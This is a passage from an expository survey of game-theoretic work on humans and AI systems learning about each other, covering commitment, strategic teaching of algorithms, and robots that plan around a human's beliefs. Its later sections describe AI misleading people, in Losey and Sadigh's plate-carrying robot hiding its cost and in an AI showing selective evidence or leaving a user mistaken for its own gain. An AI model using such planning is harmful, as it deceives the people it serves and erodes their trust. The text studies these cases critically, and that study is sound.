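Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient method can find the best menu, or even a useful approximation of it, unless P = NP. An efficient method does exist if the menu can assign random mixtures of commitments and must make honesty the best choice for every type.

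### Responding slowly

A different defence is to make the human wait for any benefit. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a leader who commits to a learning algorithm that the follower knows. The follower's action in one round affects the leader's behaviour only after *D* further rounds. If her payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything she could gain from misleading the leader is worth at most

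γ^*D* + γ^(*D*+1) + … = γ^*D*/(1 − γ)

to her today. She will therefore never choose an action that is worse than her best response by more than this amount.

In the checking game, the human can gain at most 2 per round by changing the AI's future behaviour, since she can always get 1 by checking and never gets more than 3. She would therefore sacrifice at most 2γ^*D*/(1 − γ) in the present round. The table shows this limit for γ = 0.9.

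| Delay in rounds | Most she would give up now | Rates at which she might pretend |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 7.0 | any above 1/3 |
| **30** | 0.85 | 1/3 to 0.62 |
| **60** | 0.036 | 1/3 to 0.345 |

A delay of ten rounds has no effect, because pretending never loses her more than 2 in a round. With a delay of 60 rounds, she relies truthfully at any rate above about 0.345. The AI can commit to a rate just above that and earn about 3.65. This protects the AI but leaves her with little more than the 1 she would have earned by being honest from the start.

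If she is more patient, the delay has to be much longer. With γ = 0.99, the AI would need about 860 rounds to get the same protection.

Delay also slows down learning. The simplest method is to run *D* copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn, but this can multiply the total loss from learning by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues do better in several settings by working in batches, which here would mean testing one verification rate for many rounds before using any of the results. For example, when a seller is learning what price to charge, the total loss grows roughly as √*T* + 1/(1 − γ). For a million rounds and γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,100, whereas multiplying the two terms would give 100,000.

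The learning algorithm must also tolerate wrong answers. Close to the threshold, the human loses little by pretending that no practical delay will stop her, and a single change in her response can lower the AI's payoff by 2. The AI therefore has to treat responses near the threshold as unreliable and avoid that region.

A developer who has just collected useful data has an incentive to use it straight away, and a human who foresees this will go back to pretending. In the model of Haghtalab and colleagues, a third party controls the flow of information and can hold the data back. A fixed schedule for retraining could serve the same purpose if the developer couldn't depart from it.

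### People against learning algorithms

In what game theorists call strategic teaching, a player accepts poor payoffs for a while to change what an opponent does later. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008; final version in *Economic Theory*, 2010) tested whether people do this against computers. More than 600 people took part, most over the internet and some in a laboratory in Bonn. They knew their opponent was a computer but not how it made its choices.

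The game was a Cournot duopoly over 40 rounds. Each firm chose a quantity, and each unit earned 108 minus the total quantity, with a minimum of zero. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 36 and earn 1,296 per round. A Stackelberg leader produces 54 and earns 1,458, while the follower produces 27 and earns 729.

Each participant faced one of five algorithms. All of them made some random choices, which made their rules harder to guess.

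| Algorithm | How it chose its quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | best reply to the human's last quantity | people soon exploited it |
| **Fictitious play** | best reply to the human's whole record | people exploited it |
| **Trial and error** | moved in steps of 4 and turned back when profit fell | people soon exploited it |
| **Reinforcement learning** | favoured quantities near those that had earned most | highest profits for people, but very variable |
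| **Imitation** | copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round | earned more than people did on average |

Teaching pays off quickly against the best-response algorithm. If the human raises output from 36 to 54 while the computer is still producing 36, her profit falls from 1,296 to 972. In the next round the computer cuts its output to 27 and she earns 1,458. She gains 162 in each round after the first, so two of these rounds recover the 324 she lost.

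Most people who exploited this algorithm or the trial-and-error one did so by acting as a Stackelberg leader, but some found more profitable methods. Repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42, for example, would earn the human a calculated average of 1,520 per round if the algorithm had no random element, more than a Stackelberg leader gets. The first quantity floods the market, and the best-response algorithm reacts by producing nothing in the next round. A forward-looking player can therefore earn more against an opponent that reacts only to the last round than against an ordinary follower.

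A computer that imitates is hard to teach because it doesn't choose its output by working out what would be profitable. When the human produces 54 and the computer 36, she earns more, so the computer copies her and both then earn nothing. If she cuts her output to 27, she earns 729 and the computer 1,458, so it stays at 54 and she becomes the follower. Dürsch and colleagues found that people were much more aggressive towards computers than other participants had been towards human opponents in a similar experiment. This aggression raised their profits against best response and fictitious play, but against imitation both sides made very low profits or even losses.

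The experiment is good evidence that people teach algorithms without knowing how the algorithms work. The internet players' only reward was a place on a public list of high scores. However, the duopoly setting favours teaching, because a best-responding rival gives way when the human produces more, whereas a best-responding AI in the checking game never does.

### How far ahead a user has to look

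To teach a recommendation system or chatbot anything, users may have to act against their own impulses. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to engage with an item, but whose impulses then determine how long she stays. The algorithm maximises the time she spends. One example is a chatbot that charges by use and keeps an engineer talking when he wants a quick answer.

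There are two kinds of item. The tempting kind holds every user's attention for longer, but some users get a higher reward from the other kind. The users lead by committing to how often they engage with each kind, and the algorithm follows, updating its estimate of a user's type after each response.

Let *r*ₐ be the user's reward from a tempting item and *r*ᵦ her higher reward from a worthwhile one. Suppose that users who prefer tempting items are common enough for the algorithm to show those by default. If she accepts them, she gets *r*ₐ in every step, worth *r*ₐ/(1 − γ). If she refuses the first one and the algorithm then switches, she gets nothing now and *r*ᵦ in every later step, worth γ*r*ᵦ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is greater than *r*ₐ/*r*ᵦ. In terms of her effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead she looks, the condition is

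1/(1 − γ) > *r*ᵦ/(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ).

The user has to look more than 5 steps ahead when the rewards are 1 and 0.8, and more than 20 steps ahead when they are 1 and 0.95, although she also has less to gain in the second case. A user with a shorter horizon engages with everything, and the algorithm keeps showing her tempting items. She then serves the algorithm's objective even though she is formally the leader.

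Shirali shows that a small, costly signal can shorten this critical horizon. Suppose the user can click a button that has no direct benefit to her and lowers her payoff by *c*. If *c* is small enough, the critical horizon becomes

[*r*ᵦ − (*kr*ₐ − *c*)] / (*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ),

where *k* is the time a worthwhile item holds her divided by the time a tempting one does. With rewards of 1 and 0.8, *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The click identifies her, so she no longer has to refuse every tempting item to show what she wants. She can engage with almost half of them. If she engaged with more than half, the algorithm would gain more time by showing her tempting items even after it had identified her.

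A free button wouldn't necessarily be better, because users of every type could click it, and the algorithm might then learn nothing. In this model, though, users have no reason to pretend to be another type, since the algorithm's best response to their true type is what they want.

Shirali's results are purely theoretical and assume that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type behaves. But Shirali cites two earlier studies with evidence that people act strategically towards recommendation systems, exaggerating how their tastes differ from other users'.

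### Each side modelling the other

A developer who knows that people may pretend can no longer simply assume that their behaviour is sincere. The developer may discount a human's refusal to rely on the AI, the human may expect this and refuse for longer, and the developer may allow for that too, in principle without end.

Each side's reasoning about the other can end at an equilibrium, where neither would change its behaviour after thinking one step further. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* points to work by Kolumbus and Nisan on the Nash equilibria of games in which several players manipulate at the same time. But players need not reason that far. *Game Theory of Mind* describes each player by a limit on strategic sophistication. A player with a low limit might treat the opponent's behaviour as fixed, while one with a higher limit allows for the opponent's reactions. In practice,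 such a player needs to know how sophisticated the opponent is, and that question has a definite answer.

The payoffs also limit how long a pretence can last. Suppose the human holds out for a verification rate of 0.8, and the developer suspects that she would accept less. If the AI stays at 0.34, she loses only 0.02 per round by refusing to rely on it, since relying would give her 1.02 and checking gives her 1. Her refusal lowers the AI's payoff from 3.66 to 1.66. If the AI stays at 0.6, she loses 0.8 per round by refusing.

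Suppose she expects the AI to give in after *N* rounds. With γ = 0.9, she does better to accept 0.34 only if *N* is at least 41, but she does better to accept 0.6 if *N* is at least 6. Because she loses almost nothing by refusing 0.34, the AI's best commitment against an honest human is weak against one who may be pretending, and a more generous offer is easier to maintain.

Pretending also has to change what the AI does for the person who pretends. If an AI adapts to each user separately, a user gets the whole benefit of teaching it. If the developer instead retrains one model on pooled data from a million users, she still bears the full loss from checking the AI when she would rather rely on it, but her effect on the model is negligible. She then does best to act like a myopic human, unless enough users coordinate, as the ride-sharing drivers did when they switched off their apps together.

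## Planning with a model of how the human learns

An AI that knows how a human learns can plan for what she will believe later as well as for what she will do now. Dimitrakakis and colleagues left this case open in 2017. Stating it formally takes only a small change to the models described so far, but solving it can be much harder.

### The human's estimate as part of the state

Let *s* be the state of the world and θ the human's estimate of whatever she is unsure about, such as how often the AI verifies its answers or how dangerous a lane is. Each round has three steps:

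1. The AI takes an action *a*₁, and the human takes an action *a*₂ with probability *h*(*a*₂ | *s*, θ), which depends on her estimate.
2. The world moves to a new state *s′* with probability μ(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂).
3. Her estimate changes to θ′ = *f*(θ, *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s′*), where *f* is her learning rule.

The pair (*s*, θ) contains everything that affects the next round. If the AI knows *h* and *f* and can see θ, it therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the human's learning is part of the transition model. It can choose actions to influence her estimate, much as it chooses actions to change *s*.

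Suppose the human in the checking game finds out after every round whether the AI verified. Her new estimate of how often it verifies is 0.85 times the old one, plus 0.15 if the AI verified. The weight of 0.85 is the median that Shachat and Swarthout estimated. She relies on the AI when her estimate is above one third. A simple plan for the AI is to skip whenever her estimate would still be above one third afterward, and to verify otherwise. This settles into a five-round cycle: verify, skip, verify, skip, skip. She always relies, the AI averages 3.6 and she averages 1.2. An AI that verified a random 40% of its answers would average only about 3 with her, because runs of skipped answers would often lead her to check again.

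The AI does not need to commit here, because she responds to its past actions and not to her forecast of its next choice. But the plan depends on her learning in exactly this way. If she noticed the cycle, she could rely on the verified answers and check the rest, earning 1.8 per round.

If the AI cannot see the human's estimate, its problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The AI must keep a probability for each estimate she might hold and plan for how those probabilities will change. In the checking game this is a minor difficulty because her starting estimate soon stops mattering. Three verified answers in a row raise her estimate above one third, wherever it started. Hidden estimates cause more trouble when she sees evidence that the AI doesn't, or when she learns from only some rounds.

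The problem is hardest when the AI does not know the human's learning rule *f*. The AI then has to infer *f* from the person's behaviour while its own actions keep changing the person's estimate.

### Learning about the AI and learning about the world

The human can learn about the AI's policy or about the world, and the two kinds of learning need different evidence. In the lane example, the driver overrides the AI in the fast lane because she puts the accident risk there at 6% instead of 1%. She would accept the fast lane if she put its risk at 5.5% or less.

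An AI that always takes the medium lane lets her learn its policy perfectly but gives her no evidence about the fast lane, if she judges each lane separately. An AI that always chooses the fast lane gives her no evidence either, because she overrides it before she can observe anything. In both cases her mistake can last indefinitely. The mixed policy, which takes the fast lane 68% of the time, does give her evidence.

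The number of accident-free fast-lane trips she needs to see depends on how firmly she holds her belief. Suppose she gives it the weight of 100 earlier trips, six of which ended in accidents. Ten fast-lane trips without an accident lower her estimate to 6/110, or about 5.45%. She then accepts the fast lane outright, which raises the value of a trip from 8.55 to 9. Under the mixed policy, it takes about 15 trips to get ten in the fast lane, and the chance that all ten are accident-free is about 90%. If her belief had the weight of 1,000 trips, she would need 91 accident-free trips in the fast lane, and the chance of that is only about 40%.

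The AI doesn't have to wait until she is fully persuaded. After four accident-free trips in the fast lane, she would accept a policy that uses that lane up to 80% of the time, and after eight, up to 95%.

So far she has known the AI's policy. Suppose instead that she lets the AI drive for ten trips and estimates its policy from them. If she learned nothing about the risks, she would override the AI whenever it had taken the fast lane seven times or more, which happens about 60% of the time with the mixed policy. But safe trips in the fast lane also lower her estimate of the risk. If seven of the ten trips used the fast lane safely, she would estimate that the AI uses it 70% of the time and let it keep driving, because she would now accept a policy that used it up to 91% of the time. If one of those seven trips had an accident, she would put the risk at about 6.5%, override the AI, and stop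 getting evidence that could correct her estimate.

The human's knowledge of the fast lane's risk stays accurate whatever the AI does next, but an AI without commitment can change its policy as soon as she has learned it.

### A robot that fails on purpose

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who learns about the world, specifically what a robot can do. The person and the robot clear a table together. When the robot reaches for a bottle, it knocks a bin off the table unless the person has moved another bin out of the way. It also can't lift the farther bottle unless she pours out the water first. Only the robot has this information at the start. The payoff table gives the number of objects cleared, which both try to maximise.

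| | Human clears cups only | Also moves a bin | Also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot stays idle** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot takes the nearer bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot takes both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In each round, the robot acts first and the person responds with what she believes is best. At first she only clears cups. After seeing the result of a robot action, she learns the right response to it with probability α, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues set α at 0.9.

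With three rounds to play, the robot should reach for both bottles and fail. This gives an expected 0 in the first round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, a total of 7.56. Taking the nearer bottle every time gives 6.78, and staying idle gives 6. With only two rounds, failing on purpose would give 3.6, less than the 4 from staying idle, so teaching would no longer be worthwhile.

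The robot's plan is much easier to compute if the robot can see what she has learned. In that case, one optimal plan is for the robot to keep using the best action she has learned to respond to, once she has learned any. If it were worth teaching her a better one later, it would have been worth more to teach it earlier, when more rounds were left to benefit. The time needed to find this plan grows in proportion to the number of robot actions times the number of rounds. If the robot can't see what she has learned, each action is untried, tried with an unknown result, or known to be learned. That makes 3*ᵐ* states for *m* actions, or 59,049 for ten.

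Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their model on 60 people. They compared it with a robot that assumed a person who learned from one of its actions would learn about all of them. That robot took the nearer bottle first, because this earned 1 instead of 0 and, under its assumption, would teach the person just as much. The team reward was 42% higher with the new model when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter asked people after each round how they would respond next time and gave the robot their answers.

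The people did not behave quite as the model assumed. In the group that saw the robot fail with both bottles, 73% had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, compared with the 90% the model assumed, though everyone had by the third. Some people emptied it before they had any reason to, explaining that there was enough time. The comparison also favoured the new model, because in this task lessons about one action did not carry over to another. In simulations of random tasks, the new model's advantage shrank as the number of rounds grew, because people eventually learned the payoffs under either model.

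### A robot that misleads

If a human infers an AI's objective from its actions, the AI has a reason to choose actions that influence what she infers. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, model such a human with a state that contains the world, her objective and her belief about the robot's objective. They call her trusting if she interprets each robot action as if the robot assumed she already knew its objective, so she never considers that the robot might be trying to influence her.

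In their example, a human and a robot set a table in two steps. Each can carry up to two plates per step, but they can't both carry plates at the same time. Each gets a payoff of 1 for every plate on the table at the end. Carrying *n* plates in one step lowers the robot's payoff by 0.2*n*² and the human's by 0.25*n*². The human knows how much carrying plates lowers her own payoff, but not how much it lowers the robot's.

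| What the human knows or assumes | Robot carries | Human carries | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She knows the robot's cost** | 2, then 2 | nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| **She is trusting** | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **She is suspicious and expects a low cost** | 2, then 2 | nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| **She is suspicious and has little idea of the cost** | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

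If the robot's cost is θ*n*², a second plate adds 1 to its payoff and subtracts 3θ. A robot that wasn't hiding its cost would therefore carry two plates whenever θ is below one third. When the robot carries only one, the trusting human concludes that θ is at least one third and brings two plates herself. The robot's true θ is 0.2, and her mistake halves her payoff.

A suspicious human realises that a robot with a low cost might carry one plate just to mislead her. If she was already fairly sure that the cost was low, her average estimate after seeing one plate is 0.22, and she carries nothing. A trusting human with the same initial expectations ends up at 0.43. But suspicion protects her only because she expected a low cost. If she starts out thinking any cost between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely, seeing one plate still persuades her, even though she knows it may be a trick.

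A robot can mislead a person without hurting her. Losey and Sadigh also simulate a human and a robot who push a table towards a goal. The human at first believes that the robot gives much less weight to its own effort than it really does. A robot that plans with the trusting model first pulls the table away from the goal, which convinces her to do more of the work. Both the human and the robot do better overall than when the robot never pulls the table back, and the robot has to pull less if she learns quickly. If she doesn't learn at all, the pulling is wasted and the robot can do worse than one that never pulls back.

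They then asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pole on a cart with help from a robot that pushed the pole the wrong way at the start. People did significantly more of the balancing than they did with a robot that always helped, but the pole stayed upright for less time. They also agreed less that the robot was trying to keep the pole upright (3.45 on a seven-point scale, down from 5.60), although this was one of its goals. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot barely changed, so they seem to have been misled without becoming less confident.

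This is evidence that such behaviour can mislead people. It doesn't show that a robot can plan such behaviour for real users, because the robot followed a simple rule inspired by the model. Computing a full plan requires finding the equilibria of the game with known objectives, and Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that this quickly becomes infeasible in larger problems.

### Estimating the learning rule from people

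Nikolaidis and colleagues assume a learning rule for the human, as do Losey and Sadigh. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) instead estimate one from data in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. Their human operates a robot arm and may misjudge how it moves, for example by underestimating its inertia. She could also be learning about her own preferences or changing her goal.

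Tian and colleagues assume that the human chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is how good each action would be if her current estimate were right. Nobody can observe her estimate, but her actions give indirect evidence of it. Tian and colleagues search for the starting estimate and the learning rule that together make the recorded actions most likely. The rule can be a neural network and doesn't have to be Bayesian, since people have many biases.

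In general this search is intractable, because every change in her estimate changes her whole plan. The computer would have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate rule at each moment of each recording. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the arm's motion is linear and her reward is quadratic. A standard equation from control theory then gives her best action for any estimate. Her estimates must fit this form, but they can change in complex ways.

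The robot includes the fitted rule in its planning problem, as in the formal model above. In a study with a seven-jointed arm, Tian and colleagues found that a robot planning this way could help people become better operators. They describe influencing human learning as an open problem.

Fitting the learning rule to recordings of people using an unfamiliar robot makes it easier to study how a person learns while influencing what she learns. But a rule that fits those recordings may be wrong for the unusual experiences that a planning robot creates, and it applies only to one kind of task. The method also relies on an assumed link between a person's estimates and her actions. If she moves the arm cautiously because she is tired, the model may incorrectly represent her as misjudging its inertia.

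An AI that learns the rule during the interaction has to experiment. In the lane example, suppose one driver's belief has the weight of 100 trips and another's has the weight of 1,000. After eight accident-free trips in the fast lane, both still accept the mixed policy, so the AI can't tell them apart by their behaviour. Announcing a policy that takes the fast lane 90% of the time would distinguish them. The first driver would accept it, and the AI would gain about 0.3 per trip. The second would override it, so the AI would lose about 4 on that trip and the driver would learn nothing from it about the fast lane.

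Kleine Büning and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which the AI learns the human's rewards. They prove that if the AI can freely shape the human's surroundings, there is some AI policy to which her best response identifies her rewards completely, except for their scale and zero point. But finding that policy generally requires already knowing the rewards.

### Doing without a model of learning

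Radanovic and colleagues, by contrast, assume nothing about how the human learns except that her policy changes slowly. The human and AI share a reward and repeat a task over *T* episodes. In every episode, each chooses a policy without knowing the other's, then sees the other's policy afterwards.

They measure her change between two episodes by adding up the absolute differences in her action probabilities in each state and taking the largest total. If it is at most of order *T*^(−α), their algorithms keep the AI's regret to order

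*T*^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4).

Suppose there are a million episodes, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the human can change by at most 0.001 each time, then α = 1/2 and the bound on regret, ignoring constants, is about 52,000, or 0.05 per episode. If she can change by 0.25 each time, the bound is about 0.55 per episode, which is hardly useful. If the permitted change doesn't shrink as the number of episodes *T* grows, no efficient algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than *T*, assuming a standard problem about finding patterns in noisy data is as hard as computer scientists believe.

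Radanovic and colleagues designed algorithms that give more weight to recent episodes. The simplest restarts its learning at regular intervals, but this can change the AI's policy abruptly, and they point out that a person might respond badly. They therefore designed another that changes the policy gradually and has a guarantee of the same order.

Regret ignores what the human might have learned from a different AI. Radanovic and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the task is "smooth". This means that there is a best pair of policies, with value *V*\*, and that the AI's part of it works reasonably well whatever the human does. Specifically, it earns at least λ*V*\* − μ*V*, where *V* is what the AI's actual policy earns with the same human. If the AI has little regret, its average payoff is about as high as that part would have earned. So *V* is at least about λ*V*\* − μ*V*, which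 means that

*V* ≥ λ*V*\*/(1 + μ).

For example, with λ = 0.9 and μ = 0.2, the pair gets at least about three quarters of the best possible value in the long run.

A human who learns slowly can still change her behaviour suddenly. In the checking game, a human who plays a best response switches completely from relying to checking when her estimate falls from 0.34 to 0.33. This is a change of 2 by the measure of Radanovic and colleagues, the largest possible. Their condition suits a human who gradually changes how often she relies on the AI, but not one with a sharp threshold.

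### When humans respond only to the past

A 2026 paper brings commitment back into this kind of model. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI should maximise people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. For one person, they define power as

log₂ of the sum over possible goals of *C*^ζ,

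where *C* is her probability of reaching a goal, discounted for delay, and ζ is a number greater than 1, for which they suggest 2. Someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

To calculate *C*, the AI needs a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham assume that people adapt to what the AI has done so far, which is part of the current state, and not to its policy, which they cannot observe. This assumption fits the learning human better than the 2017 model does, but Heitzig and Potham don't explain where the AI would get its model of behaviour.

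They also prove that, under the following assumptions, the AI should commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. The human is perfectly rational, and her goals don't depend on whether the AI commits. She may have wrong beliefs about what the AI will do, but she gives some probability to everything it hasn't ruled out. The AI maximises her power exactly and can bind itself to any deterministic policy.

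The main step of the proof is that such a commitment doesn't change what the AI does, so any plan of hers works just as well as before. But she now knows what the AI will do and can choose the plan that best suits its behavior. Her chance of reaching each goal therefore cannot fall, and it usually rises.

Here the whole benefit comes from what she knows, whereas a Stackelberg leader gains from being bound to a policy it would otherwise abandon. Suppose an AI in the checking game would always verify because its objective counts her interests, but she thinks it verifies only a quarter of the time. She checks and gets 1. If the AI commits to verifying, its behavior stays the same, but she relies on it and gets 3. With its original payoffs, the AI would always skip, so the equivalent commitment is to skip. If she had wrongly believed that it verified half the time, this commitment would lead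 her to check instead of relying. Her payoff would rise from 0 to 1 and the AI's would fall from 4 to 2, so the AI has reason to leave her mistaken.

The proof supports the claim that this commitment is at least as good as none, but it is less convincing on the claim that no other commitment is better, because a different commitment would change the AI's behaviour as well as her beliefs. Suppose a robot has to hand her a parcel, and each of them chooses the front or the back door at the same time. If they choose the same door, the handover works half the time at the front and every time at the back. She is 90% sure that the robot will go to the front, so she goes there, and the robot's best choice is to go there too. Committing to the front leaves her chance of getting the parcel at one half, whereas committing to the back would raise it to 1, because she would go there too. Counting the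 opposite goal of avoiding the handover doesn't change the comparison. An AI that is meant to empower someone may therefore still have to reason like a Stackelberg leader.

Heitzig and Potham add that an AI usually can't explain a complicated policy in full. One of their suggestions is to offer the human a few buttons, each of which commits the AI to a different policy. The AI would choose the policies to cover her possible goals as well as it can.

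### Teaching and manipulation

A planner that can make a person's estimate more accurate can also make it less accurate, depending on its objective. Tian and colleagues describe teaching as choosing actions that quickly correct a person's understanding, but in their formal problem the robot changes that understanding in whatever way earns it the most reward.

In the lane example, the shared goal favours teaching because the trip is worth most once the driver accepts the fast lane. In the checking game, the AI only needs the human's estimate to stay above one third, whether or not that estimate is accurate.

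Losey and Sadigh see a good use for misleading people. Robots that help patients recover movement often help too much, and a robot that seems less willing to help could get patients to do more themselves. In their simulation of the table, the person and the robot both did better, which supports the idea that misleading people can benefit them. The plates example shows how the same planning can harm a person when her objective differs from the robot's.

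Judging an AI's influence by whether people end up with true beliefs can give a different answer from judging it by whether they benefit. Heitzig and Potham expect that even an AI designed to empower people might give them false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would lead them to a worse outcome. They suggest lowering the AI's reward when people's beliefs about others differ from the AI's own model of how people behave. This would discourage deliberate deception, but it would also encourage the AI to spread any mistakes in its model.

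An AI can mislead someone without showing her anything false. Suppose the fast lane's accident risk is 0.2% on dry days and 2.6% on wet days, and a third of days are wet, so the average risk is 1%. If the AI takes the fast lane only on dry days, the driver will see ten trips in a row without an accident 98% of the time, compared with 90% if it took the lane regardless of the weather. If she doesn't notice the selection, she will eventually estimate the risk at 0.2%, a fifth of the true average. Her original mistake made her too cautious, but this one could lead her to accept the fast lane when she shouldn't.

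One practical test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. The robot with the plates would fail this test if the human expected its cost to be low, while the robot that failed with both bottles would pass easily. If that robot had told people to move the bin and empty the bottle, and they had done so, the team could have cleared four objects in every round, or 12 in total, compared with the 7.56 expected from teaching by failure.
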